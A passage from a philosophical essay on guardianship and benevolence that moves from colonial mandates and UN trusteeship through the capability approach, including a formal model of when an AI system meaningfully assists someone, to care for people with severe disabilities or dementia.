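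Mill had a personal interest in the matter, having worked for the East India Company for 35 years, but he was sincere about the conditions. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he compared such rule to the leading-strings that held up toddlers, and allowed it only as a way of "gradually training the people to walk alone". In his test for philanthropy, he also rejected help that replaces a person's own efforts.

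The comparison with children is the weak point. Locke let parents decide for a child because she can't yet reason about the rules she lives under. India in 1859 was full of adults who could reason well, including judges, merchants and clerks who had worked for the Company. They lacked a government that answered to them, and neither the Company nor the British Crown, which took over its rule in 1858, gave them one. Another problem is that Mill required the despot's methods to succeed, but named nobody outside the ruling power who could declare that they had failed.

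After the First World War, the victors had to decide what to do with the colonies of Germany and the Ottoman Empire. In Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919), they described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world, and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation". An "advanced" nation would govern each territory under a mandate from the League. It had to send the League a yearly report, which a commission of experts examined, an outside check that Mill had left out.

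The League of Nations Covenant contained a clear promise to end tutelage only for the former Ottoman territories, such as Iraq and Syria, once they could stand alone. It contained no such promise for the African and Pacific territories, and it allowed the mandatory power to govern South West Africa as an integral part of its own territory.

The United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship in 1945. Under Article 76 of its Charter, a trustee had to promote the inhabitants' progress toward self-government or independence, taking account of each territory's circumstances and its people's freely expressed wishes. The inhabitants could petition the UN, which could also visit the territories. The Charter set no date by which any territory had to become self-governing or independent.

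### Two territories

In 1949 the General Assembly had to settle the future of Italian Somaliland, which Britain had captured during the war. It decided to return the territory to Italy as trustee, although the Somali Youth League, the main nationalist party, had campaigned against this. But it also decided that Somaliland would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement. The Assembly approved it on 2 December 1950, so Italian rule had a public deadline of 2 December 1960.

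Because the date for independence was set, the Italians had to train Somalis to run the country. Somali officials were in charge of the districts by 1956, and in the same year voters elected an assembly and a Somali prime minister took office. An Advisory Council with members from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat in Mogadishu, and UN missions visited. Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, and united with the former British territory to its north.

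South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate in 1920. Two years later the South African administration bombed the Bondelswarts, a small Nama community that had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred people. The League's commission criticised the operation but had no power to do more. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the UN for permission to absorb the territory and claimed that most inhabitants agreed. Herero leaders disputed this, and an Anglican priest, Michael Scott, took their petitions to New York. The UN General Assembly refused the request. South Africa declined to sign a trusteeship agreement and soon stopped sending reports.

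The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa's mandate over Namibia was still in force and that South Africa had to report to the UN. South Africa ignored the opinion. Ethiopia and Liberia then sued. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote to dismiss the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal interest in it. The General Assembly ended the mandate later that year, and in 1971 the Court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal. Namibia became independent in March 1990, after a long guerrilla war.

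| | Italian Somaliland | South West Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Italy | South Africa |
| Last date for leaving | December 1960 | None |
| Outside supervision | Advisory Council on the spot, UN missions | League commission, later a UN that South Africa defied |
| Length of the guardianship | 10 years | 70 years |

The date explains only part of the difference between Italy and South Africa. Italy had lost the war, wanted to join the UN and had few settlers in a poor territory, while South Africa had diamonds, a large white population and a frontier to defend. Still, the date mattered because it left Italy nothing to argue about. Without it, Italy might well have found reasons to stay until 1975, and the Assembly would have had to refute each one.

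### "Not yet"

In 1968 South Africa's parliament passed a law on the "Development of Self-Government for Native Nations in South West Africa", which divided the African inhabitants by ethnic group and promised each group its own institutions. The government could present this as guiding each people toward independence at its own pace. In practice, the law broke up the territory and kept South Africa in control of the most important matters.

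A guardian who also judges when his ward is ready for independence can always say "not yet", and he may be right because he has not prepared her. A trustee government that has trained no administrators can truthfully say that the territory lacks them, just as a guardian who never taught his ward to read can truthfully say that she isn't fit to manage her money. The guardian can also cite any failure during his rule as a reason to continue it, and can raise the standard if the ward unexpectedly meets it.

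An observer learns little about a guardian's sincerity from a single "not yet". Suppose that a self-serving guardian would always give this answer, and that a sincere one would give it with a probability of 0.9 after five years, 0.5 after twenty and 0.1 after fifty. An observer who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would, on hearing the answer, put the probability that the guardian is sincere at 47 per cent after five years, 33 per cent after twenty and 9 per cent after fifty. These figures are invented, but in general refusal becomes good evidence of bad faith only after most of the ward's life has passed.

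Even sincere estimates of when a territory will be ready to govern itself can be wrong by many years. In 1954 a UN mission visited Tanganyika, a British trust territory, and suggested that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. The British government objected to setting any such timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, seven years after the visit.

In December 1960 the General Assembly tried to end the use of readiness as a condition for independence. Resolution 1514, the declaration on independence for colonial countries, passed by 89 votes to none, with nine countries abstaining, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. Its third paragraph states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

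The Assembly evidently meant to rule out even honest delay by a guardian whose ward truly isn't ready. The word "pretext" alone might not cover that case, but the fifth paragraph asked for immediate steps to transfer all power to the inhabitants, without conditions. Ruling out honest delay makes sense if outsiders can't tell it from dishonest delay, and also if independence is a right, because people don't have to prove they are ready before enjoying a right. In Darwall's terms, the Assembly was asking colonial powers for respect, regardless of the quality of their care.

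### Leaving too soon

A guardian can also leave for selfish reasons. Britain wanted to end its mandate in Iraq, and by 1930 it had a treaty that would let it keep air bases there afterwards. The League's commission doubted that Iraq's minorities would be safe. Its general conditions for ending a mandate included a government able to keep order and laws that gave everyone equal justice. But it relied heavily on Britain's word, and the British High Commissioner accepted moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of the League's confidence. Iraq became independent in October 1932. In August 1933 its army massacred at least several hundred Assyrian Christians around the village of Simele.

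The Belgian Congo is the best-known case. In 1955 a Belgian academic, Jef Van Bilsen, caused an outcry by proposing to make the colony independent in thirty years, which many Belgians thought absurdly fast. After riots in 1959 the Belgian government changed its mind, and in early 1960 it agreed to leave on 30 June. The country had fewer than thirty university graduates, and its army had no Congolese officers. The army mutinied within a week of independence, Belgian troops returned without the new government's consent, and the province of Katanga broke away with Belgian support.

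These cases show that a hasty departure can do terrible harm, but they are a poor argument for longer guardianship. Belgium had governed the Congo since 1908 and had trained almost nobody to replace its officials. Another thirty years would have helped only if Belgium had used them differently, and some Belgians began to think about training replacements only when they faced the prospect of leaving. Belgium's actions after independence also caused much of the damage.

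Somalia is harder to judge. Its elected governments lasted nine years, and its first president stepped down peacefully after losing the 1967 election. The army seized power two years later, and the state collapsed in 1991. Ten years of trusteeship may have been too short to build a government that could last, but nobody knows whether Italy would have built a better one in thirty. Events in the three decades after independence also contributed heavily to the collapse.

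A guardian can also give up control and go on helping, so the choice is not simply between staying and leaving. After independence, a former colony can hire foreign teachers, borrow money and ask for advice, and it can dismiss bad advisers. Resolution 1514 rules out none of this. A shortage of engineers gives a people reason to want help from abroad, but it doesn't explain why the helpers should also appoint its government.

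### What makes the promise credible

South Africa and Italy both claimed to be preparing people for self-government, and by Mill's account so did his employers. The claim is easy to make and helps defend foreign rule, so a self-serving guardian has at least as much reason to make it as a sincere one. On its own, it is almost no evidence of benevolence. But it does give critics a commitment to hold the guardian to, and Scott could not have accused South Africa of betraying a trust if it had never accepted one.

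A fixed date adds much more, because anyone can check whether the guardian has kept it. Krimerman reports that Ellerman likes the idea of limiting jobs in co-operative firms to perhaps eight to ten years, after which workers would have to help start a new firm. He compares this to pushing a bird out of the nest. The drawback is that a fixed date applies regardless of how the dependent is doing. It therefore suits a country, which will have plenty of capable adults on any date, much better than a child with a serious illness.

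An end date is better evidence of a guardian's motives when the guardian chose it. A self-serving guardian would be reluctant to volunteer for an early and binding date, because doing so gives up a chance to stay. Italy had to accept the date as a condition of returning to Somaliland, so its compliance is weak evidence that it cared about Somalis, though the date protected them regardless of Italy's motives.

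Unlike a fixed date, outside judges can respond to circumstances. They also take the decision away from the party that gains from delay, and Camacho's example of the slave owner shows why that party's objections should carry little weight. But judges need independence and power. The UN Charter divided the seats on the Trusteeship Council equally between countries that governed trust territories and countries that didn't, so half of its members were guardians themselves. The International Court of Justice was more independent, but South Africa stayed in Namibia for nearly nineteen years after the Court called its presence illegal.

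A right of petition is weaker still, since nobody has to grant what a petition asks. But it lets the judges hear from people who live under the guardian and know things he would leave out of a report. Under the League, the inhabitants of a mandate had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. The UN also heard petitioners in person. In 1955 Julius Nyerere, a schoolteacher who led Tanganyika's new nationalist party, argued before the Trusteeship Council in New York that his country should govern itself. He argued well enough to cast doubt on the claim that Tanganyika needed another generation to produce people able to govern it.

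## The capability approach: a threshold of real options

Colonial governments could keep saying "not yet" partly because nobody had settled how much their subjects had to be able to do. The capability approach proposes a level of ability for individuals, but it makes whoever is responsible for a dependent ensure that she can reach that level, rather than making her reach it to earn her freedom.

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began the capability approach in the 1970s. In *Creating Capabilities*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) turns it into a theory of the minimum that governments owe everyone. Both judge how a person is doing by her capabilities, her real opportunities to do or be things she has reason to value. What she owns and how satisfied she feels are less reliable guides.

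### One bicycle, two people

Suppose a charity gives identical bicycles to Amina and Rosa, neighbours who would both like to work in a town two hours away on foot. Amina knows how to ride, so she can now get there in forty minutes. Rosa never learned, so she still has to walk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) also uses a bicycle to explain the approach's terms. The bicycle is a resource. How much a person can do with it depends on conversion factors, which may be personal (whether she can ride), social (whether the village lets women cycle) or environmental (whether there is a decent road). Amina has the capability of reaching the town quickly. When she rides there, she turns that capability into a functioning, which is something a person actually does or is. If she chooses to walk instead, she keeps the capability without the functioning.

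People with the same functioning can also have very different capabilities. In Sen's example, a man who is fasting and a man who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat if he wanted to.

The charity treated Amina and Rosa equally if we count resources, and perhaps also if we count satisfaction, since Rosa may be a cheerful person who likes having a bicycle to look at. Sen objected to both measures in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" A disabled man may get great pleasure from very little, while his able-bodied neighbour is hard to please. A policy of raising satisfaction would then send more help to the neighbour, although the disabled man needs it more.

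The charity could help Rosa by teaching her to cycle, but a bus or a neighbour with a cart would also get her to the town. If she had a bad hip, the bus would still help her but the lessons wouldn't. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's own developed skills and traits, from combined capabilities, which are those skills and traits together with circumstances that let her use them. Cycling lessons give Rosa an internal capability, but she has no combined capability if her village forbids women to cycle. A carer can therefore fail a dependent by not teaching her a skill, or by teaching her and then preventing her from using it.

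### Well-being and agency

A carer who wants to expand someone's options has to know what the options are for. Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, holds that we can consider a person's well-being or her agency, and that neither includes the other. Her well-being is how well her own life goes. Her agency covers all the goals she has reason to pursue, including some that do her no good. For example, a doctor who leaves a comfortable hospital post for a clinic in a war zone will be poorer, more tired and in more danger, but she may still be right to go.

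Sen's second distinction is between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* combines the two distinctions in a fourfold grid. A carer could therefore attend to how well the dependent lives, how well she could live if she chose to, how far she gets with her goals, or how free she is to pursue them. The guardian who never taught his ward to read has attended only to how well she lives.

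This causes some trouble for premise 2, which counts coming to direct one's own life as part of one's good. The freedom to live well plausibly belongs to a person's good, but the freedom to sacrifice one's well-being for a cause is harder to count as part of it. If the doctor's father wants only what is good for her, he has a reason to talk her out of going. If he helps her pack, he is probably acting partly from respect, which Darwall distinguished from care.

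Sen applied the same idea to whole countries in *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he treated income as a means to expanding people's real freedoms. He pointed out that men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala had a better chance of reaching old age than African American men, who were many times richer. On this view, the fading of women's empowerment gains after the "Graduation" programme was a loss in development, whatever happened to incomes.

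### Nussbaum's list and threshold

Sen never said which capabilities matter most. He refused to defend one fixed list drawn up by theorists, because he thought that people should settle the matter by public discussion. Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice has to commit itself, and she proposes ten central capabilities:

1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
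4. using the senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions, such as love and grief
6. practical reason, which means forming an idea of the good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life
7. affiliation with other people, on terms of respect
8. living in relation to animals and nature
9. play
10. control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

Nussbaum holds that a decent government must bring every citizen above an "ample" threshold in all ten central capabilities. She doesn't conclude that people must end up with equal capabilities, but she thinks those who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. She extends this to people with cognitive disabilities, which the philosopher Eva Kittay has disputed.

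The ward is healthy, safe, loved and amused, so she does well on most of the list. But the fourth capability includes literacy and basic mathematics, the sixth includes thinking critically about her own plans, and the tenth includes holding property. She falls short on all three. Her guardian can't make up for this with better meals and longer outings, because Nussbaum denies that a large amount of one capability can replace another. For example, a citizen whose government violates her religious freedom has a complaint even if she is comfortable and well fed.

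Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. A government may provide clinics and healthy food but shouldn't make adults eat it. It may require children to go to school, however, because an adult who never learned to read doesn't have the option of reading. Her one exception for adults is that governments must not offer them the choice of being humiliated. A state that gave everyone a penny and humiliated anyone who declined to pay it back would be unjust, even if people chose freely.

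Because the word "ample" is vague, a guardian could claim that a ward who can write her own name is literate enough. Nussbaum leaves the details to each country, so at least the individual carer doesn't set them.

Her theory also rests on dignity rather than love. The ward is entitled to literacy whether her guardian loves or dislikes her. Falling below the threshold means that she has not received what she was entitled to, which an observer can check without knowing her guardian's motives, but it doesn't prove that he lacks benevolence.

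### Contentment and adaptive preferences

The guardian can still answer that the ward doesn't want any of this, but people often adjust their wants to what they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Ingrid Robeyns explains several versions of the idea in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster described a process like the one in the fable, where the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen was more concerned with people in lasting poverty, who may report being happy because they have learned to take pleasure in "small mercies".

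Elster's version doesn't fit the ward, because she never wanted to read and so had no disappointment to talk herself out of. By the philosopher Serene Khader's definition, which doesn't require disappointment, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. The ward's lack of interest in reading probably meets the last two conditions. She grew up in a house where someone else did all the reading, and few people who learn to read as children wish they hadn't. It is less clear that being unable to read is inconsistent with *basic* flourishing for a woman who has a kind and reliable reader at hand. Someone who accepts Nussbaum's list will say it is, but the guardian hasn't accepted that list.

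The ward's contentment is weak evidence of good care even without the whole definition, because a ward who never had the chance to grow may be almost as likely to be content as one who did. Complaints would be more informative, since people are less likely to complain about lacking things they have never known.

How often this happens is uncertain. Robeyns reports a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, the choice to stay depended heavily on past deprivation. That is consistent with adaptation, but a teenager from a poor family may also have left because the family needed his wages. David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies, found only limited support for adaptation, and thought the evidence was hard to interpret.

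The idea is also easy to abuse. An official who dislikes what villagers want can say that oppression has deformed their preferences, then dismiss any objection they make as another effect of oppression. Khader lists three mistakes that outsiders make. They may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, as when they say a woman lacks ambition but the real problem is that no bus goes to the factory. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a mother eats less so that her children can eat more. They may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture, as a visitor might have done with the Bolivian villagers who turned down the kiln.

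According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader doesn't want the idea of adaptive preferences to be used to question the autonomy of oppressed people. She sees them as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. Someone who suspects an adaptive preference should talk to the people who hold it and work out with them what to do.

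The aunt who wants to teach the ward can therefore offer lessons without first proving that the ward's preference is adaptive. If she has misjudged the ward, the only harm is an awkward afternoon. If the ward learns to read and still prefers listening to her guardian in the evenings, her preference is much better evidence of what is good for her, because she now knows the alternative.

### A formal model of assistance

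*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses the capability approach to define when an AI system really assists someone. Its conditions apply equally well to a human carer. The model describes a competent adult at the time of an action that affects her.

She has access to certain resources, x, and has certain characteristics, c, such as good eyesight or the ability to read. She lives in a society with certain conditions, s, such as its libraries and customs. If she uses her resources in a particular way, f, she gets a particular combination of functionings, b:

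b = f(x; s, c)

Q is the set of all the combinations she could have, so it represents her freedom. Q\* is the part of Q in which she is at or above the threshold for every basic capability, and London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example. The function v represents her life plan by scoring each combination separately on each of her considered goals. The model never adds these scores together, because some people would refuse to trade family life against career at any exchange rate. One combination beats another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. M is the set of combinations in Q that nothing else in Q beats.

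An action that affects her is permissible only if it meets two conditions. Q′ and Q\*′ are the sets she has afterwards.

- **Condition 1:** if she could live above every threshold before, she still can. Q\*′ is not empty.
- **Condition 2:** for every combination in M, Q′ contains one that is at least as good on every goal.

An action can meet both conditions and still do her no good. London and Heidari say an action meaningfully benefits her if it improves her access to basic capabilities, above all by lifting her over a threshold. It also does so if it advances her life plan by giving her something better than a combination in M without leaving her worse off on the rest. A voice-controlled speaker that plays music usually does neither, so they call its benefit weak.

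Ruth, a hypothetical 78-year-old, lives alone and has begun to forget things. She cares most about cooking for her friends and walking by herself. The table scores her options out of 10, with a threshold of 5 for health and for control over her environment. The numbers are invented, and her other eight capabilities meet their thresholds throughout.

| Way of living | Health | Control | Cooking for friends | Walking alone |
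|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hosting | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Mostly walking | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Staying in | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Hosting with a meal planner | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Her daughter's arrangement | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

At first Ruth has only the top three options, all of which clear both thresholds. Hosting and walking are both in M because each is better than the other on one goal. Staying in is worse than either of them on both goals, so it is not in M.

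A friend then gives her an AI meal planner that keeps track of what is in the fridge, which adds a new option. Condition 1 holds because she can still live above the thresholds. Condition 2 holds because hosting and walking are still available. The new option also scores higher than ordinary hosting, 7 to 6 and 4 to 3, so the planner advances her life plan and is a meaningful benefit. She needs more help than before, but this doesn't count against the planner in the model.

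Now suppose Ruth's worried daughter brings in a cook and locks the front door, and this arrangement replaces all of Ruth's other options. Ruth is healthier than she has been for years, and Condition 1 still holds, but barely. Condition 2 fails because the arrangement scores 1 for cooking, compared with 6 for the hosting option, and 1 for walking, compared with 7 for the walking option. If the daughter also takes Ruth's bank card and control falls to 3, Ruth has no option above both thresholds, so Condition 1 fails too.

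London and Heidari would call this unjustified paternalism. They allow paternalism towards a competent adult only if the carer knows what the person would choose by her own values, the person lacks a relevant fact, the carer has no way to tell her in the circumstances, and the burden on her is proportionate. If Ruth were about to eat spoiled chicken, her daughter could knock the fork out of her hand. But the daughter has had months to discuss the front door with Ruth, so the third condition isn't met.

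Domination, in their sense, is having enough power over a person to make her choose what one wants, whatever she values. If the daughter controls Ruth's money and tells her that her friends have stopped calling, Ruth may "choose" to stay in. That violates Condition 2, and it also violates Condition 1 if it takes her below a threshold.

Their sense is narrower than the republican one, in which having power over someone counts as domination even if nobody uses it. Suppose Ruth's daughter has a legal right to lock the door but never does. Ruth has the same options as before, so both conditions hold. A republican would say that she has those options only because her daughter allows it, and the conditions do not take this into account. One could fix this by counting security against such interference as part of control over one's environment, so that Ruth would score lower as long as her daughter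 had the right.

The model has another gap. Read literally, its formula for improving basic capabilities compares the options in Q\* before and after a change. Someone who can't reach every threshold starts with an empty Q\*, so the formula can't count lifting her over them as an improvement, even though London and Heidari regard this as the most significant kind of benefit. This is easy to fix by counting any change from an empty Q\* to a non-empty one as an improvement.

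The model holds a person's values fixed, which creates a harder problem. Suppose the daughter spends a year persuading Ruth that cooking is a chore and walks are dangerous. The arrangement may then satisfy Condition 2 under Ruth's new values, and a carer who can change what people want could make any arrangement pass the test. London and Heidari require the values to be well informed and considered, which rules out the crudest persuasion, but they leave changes in values to later work. Until someone provides an account of such changes, it is safer to test an arrangement against the values the person held before the carer began trying to change them.

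The guardian meets both conditions because he has taken away nothing the ward already had. The conditions forbid a carer to remove good options but don't require him to add any. We can see his failure only by asking whether he has given her the benefit he could have, or brought her up to the threshold that Nussbaum thinks everyone is owed.

### What the threshold changes in the argument

In the capability approach, a carer should aim for a level of real opportunity. This differs from aiming for independence, because a person can have real opportunities with any amount of help. Rosa, for example, can get to work by bus without knowing how to drive one.

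Pettit (2001) reports that the philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, on which people fare well only through their own choice and effort, and not because somebody looks after them. Pettit thinks this criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. But it doesn't fit Nussbaum's version, which counts both enjoying good health and lying peacefully in the grass as functionings. It doesn't fit Rosa's bus either, because a person can have an option that other people provide, as long as taking it is up to her.

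The threshold also does not require parity between dependent and carer. Nussbaum sets it by what a life with dignity requires, so it does not change if the carer becomes more able.

We can then state premise 2 as the claim that a dependent's good includes an ample level of real opportunity, if she can reach it, and that directing her own life is part of that opportunity. Premise 3 gives the carer a reason to bring her to that level by whatever mix of teaching, equipment and rules works best. He still has to give up a good deal of control, because practical reason and control over one's environment are both on the list of capabilities. He also has to teach her some things even if he could do them for her, since a perfect reading service would not make her literate.

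In the example of the father and daughter, teaching her was worthwhile only if he would leave one day or if running her own affairs had some extra value. The threshold gives him a reason to teach her even if he never leaves, because a person who will always have a carer is entitled to the same minimum as anyone else. But this reason depends on Nussbaum's view of dignity, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that view.

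### When the carer could easily give more

Suppose the ward now reads well, controls her own money and meets every threshold. Her guardian learns that one phone call would get her a free place on a course in botany, a subject she has come to love. He doesn't make the call because he thinks she already has enough.

She has no grounds for complaint under Nussbaum's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as partial, because it leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds. But someone who wants another person's good wants more for her than the minimum. If the guardian cared about her, he would make the call, so his refusal is evidence that he doesn't, even though he has met every obligation on the list.

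The gap grows with the power of the carer. The first item on the list is a life of normal length, so a carer with a cheap pill that gave people another sixty healthy years could withhold it without putting anyone below the threshold. According to the encyclopedia, living to 200, like an oak, is not a human functioning, so on that view a person who dies at 85 has missed nothing that counts. Most people would find it hard to believe that such a carer wished them well.

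It seems better to treat the threshold as a fixed floor than to raise it whenever the carer can do more. Its main advantage is that it doesn't move. If it depended on what the carer could do, a poor guardian could plead that he owed his ward very little, and nobody could say what a very powerful one owed without first finding out everything he could do. Above the floor, a benevolent carer has reason to offer whatever he can easily provide and is useful to his ward by her own standards, which is close to London and Heidari's second kind of meaningful benefit.

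But more help doesn't always benefit the ward. It may only add a trivial option, such as another brand of washing liquid. It can also weaken the abilities that the threshold protects because, as Nussbaum observes, people may lose a skill that they have no opportunity to use. If the guardian has every letter summarised before the ward opens it, the ward may read less each year until she can no longer manage a contract. She is entitled to let her reading lapse, as Amina is entitled to leave her bicycle in the shed, but the guardian should tell her what is happening while she can still read well enough to change her mind.

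## Dependents who will not become independent

The guardian is easy to criticise because the ward could learn to read. Other dependents will never manage alone, however good their teachers are. If benevolence required carers to work toward a dependent's independence, nobody could be benevolent to these people, including their most devoted carers.

### Sesha

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha since *Love's Labor* (1999), her book on what societies owe to dependents and their caregivers. Sesha has cerebral palsy, a severe intellectual disability and seizures. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) says Sesha can't speak, read or walk unaided, and needs help with everything she does. She loves music, bathing, good food and company. At forty she could still grow and develop, but Kittay was quite certain that her total dependence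 would not change much.

Mayeroff's account of care fits Sesha if small steps count as growth. Lewis's account doesn't fit her, because love will never end her need for it.

Kittay understands why many disabled people prize independence. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined it as making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. The British scholar Mike Oliver argued that economic and political forces, more than bodily limitations, make disabled people dependent. Kittay accepts that unjust institutions create much needless dependence. But Heumann's definition suits someone who can decide what to wear but can't do up the buttons, and Sesha can do neither. Kittay also considers the woman who does up the buttons, whose own wishes are ignored if she is treated only as an instrument of somebody else's independence.

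She goes further and calls independence a fiction for everyone, since we all rely on other people. We do, and complete independence may be a fiction, but how much independence a person has still matters. A man who buys his bread from a baker can go to another baker, while a man whose only carer decides when he eats has nowhere else to go.

Good care can have little to do with anyone's abilities. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes how the director of Sesha's residence saw a helper wheel Sesha from the bathroom to her bedroom wrapped in a towel, along a corridor where male residents and staff could see her. The director insisted on converting an equipment room, further back, into a bedroom for Sesha. Around 1960 she had worked in a state institution where staff marched ten or twelve naked men at a time into a large room and hosed them down.

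Sesha may not have minded the corridor. The new room taught her nothing and probably gave her no new choices. In Darwall's terms, the director acted more from respect than from care, but even that description fits poorly. To respect someone is to give weight to what she herself considers good, and Sesha may have had no opinion. Yet the change left Sesha as dependent as before, and nobody would think the director less benevolent for that.

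### Thresholds and tragedy

Nussbaum holds that every citizen, including those like Sesha, is entitled to the same threshold of capabilities. She gives two reasons for not writing a shorter list for people with mental disabilities (Nussbaum 2003). A single list marks them as full human beings and citizens, and it keeps reminding everyone else to remove the obstacles facing people with these disabilities.

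American schools show why the second reason matters. In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts let the Cambridge schools exclude a boy, John Watson, because his appearance and unusual behavior distracted other children, though it admitted that he was harmless. Eighty years later a federal court in Washington ruled that a shortage of money must not harm disabled children more than others, and in 1975 Congress made the principle national law. If the list of what children like Watson are owed had been shorter, an official could have said that he already had everything on it.

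By the standard list of capabilities, Kittay's daughter Sesha will fall short all her life. Nussbaum calls this tragic, and says Sesha differs from a happy chimpanzee because her capabilities are so out of step with those of most members of her species. Kittay replies that Sesha has a very good life, full of joy and love, and that the tragedy lies in societies that exclude people like her. She thinks that if human dignity depends on meeting a norm of human functioning, any norm will leave somebody out. She would base dignity on relationships of care instead. Each of us is "some mother's child", since we wouldn't have survived if nobody had taken responsibility for us when we were helpless.

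Silvers and Stein share her worry. They doubt that people who set a standard for a decent life can remain positive, or even neutral, about those who can't reach it.

Kittay's alternative has problems too. Reviewing *Love's Labor* for The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum grants that independence isn't a condition of dignity for everyone with a mental disability, but she won't give it up as a social goal. Being some mother's child isn't enough for her nephew Arthur, who has Asperger's and Tourette's syndromes and might one day hold a job, vote and live on his own. It also isn't enough for Jamie Bérubé, a boy with Down syndrome she describes, who answered "Big" when his teacher asked the class what they wanted to be when they grew up. The other children chose jobs such as fireman or ballet dancer.

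*Love's Labor* also met criticism from within disability theory. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects that Kittay treats care relationships as prior to politics, and proposes to start instead from the disabled person's membership of the civic community. This matters most when a dependent's mother is dead or unkind, since the dependent should have a claim to a decent life even if no one presses it for her.

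Kittay and Nussbaum would probably give Sesha's carers much the same instructions, but they disagree about how to describe her life. Carers can use a threshold to decide how much to offer someone, or to judge how well she is living. Sesha's case is a serious objection only to the second use. Her carers can try to give her as much of everything on Nussbaum's list as she can use, without concluding that her life has failed where she doesn't reach the threshold.

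### Dementia and earlier wishes

Unlike Sesha, who can still gain abilities, someone with Alzheimer's disease loses them. Mayeroff's account seems to imply that nobody can care for such a person, because she doesn't grow. Krause and Boldt (2018), in *Care in Healthcare*, better describe her carers' work as maintaining and improving her well-being as far as possible when she cannot recover. They add that her present will may conflict with her well-being or with what she used to want, and philosophers disagree about which should guide her carers.

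In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's. A medical student who visited her reported that she opened her mystery novels at a different place each day, painted the same picture again and again, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she ever got Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, and antibiotics would cure it.

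Dworkin thinks Margo's carers should withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes a person's experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from her critical interests, in having her life as a whole go well by her own standards. We let competent people make choices that are bad for them, such as smoking, so we can't be respecting their autonomy simply because they know what is good for them. Dworkin concludes that we respect it so that people can shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so he thinks respecting her autonomy means following her earlier wishes rather than her present ones.

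The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that this sacrifices a contented woman to a document she no longer understands. People who sign such documents may also be wrong about what they are refusing. A healthy woman of fifty is likely to picture confusion and humiliation, and may never imagine spending her days happily painting.

Agnieszka Jaworska, in "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), questions Dworkin's requirement that an autonomous person grasp her life as a whole. She thinks it is enough that a person can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who merely wants a cigarette might be glad to lose the craving, whereas someone who values honesty thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and thinks less of herself when she lies. Many people with Alzheimer's can still value things in this way long after they have lost track of their life story.

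One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a retired scientist with Alzheimer's who became absorbed in helping a psychologist with a study of the disease. He regarded this as real scientific work and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He couldn't have organised any of this work himself. On Jaworska's view, his carers can plan for him and base the aims on his values. Dr B is then autonomous to a real degree while still depending heavily on others.

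Jaworska's argument may not apply to Margo, who perhaps only enjoys her painting and doesn't value it in this sense. In Margo's case, the choice is between Dworkin's view and Dresser's. A benevolent carer has an obvious reason to give her the antibiotics, since she would go on being happy. Dworkin's reason for withholding them is closer to respect, so an argument about what benevolence requires can't decide between the two views. But Jaworska gives carers better guidance for the long middle stage of the disease, when they decide every day whether to take a man to the laboratory or the bingo table.

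Carers influence what their patients want. Krause and Boldt's book includes a study by Annelieke Driessen of Dutch care homes, where staff try to align what residents want with what staff think they need. If a man refuses to wash, a carer might warm the bathroom, put on a song he likes and ask again. That is kind, but telling him his late wife is waiting for him in there would be tricking him. Krause and Boldt admit that the line between care and manipulation can be hard to draw. It helps to ask whether the carer would accept a second refusal.

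### Domesticated animals

A dog will never run a household, but in *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals are still entitled to a say in how they live. They are partly replying to animal advocates such as Gary Francione, who think it was wrong to make animals so dependent on people, and that we should stop breeding them and let domesticated species die out. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that dependence isn't undignified in itself, that people are dependent too, and that what matters is how those with power respond.

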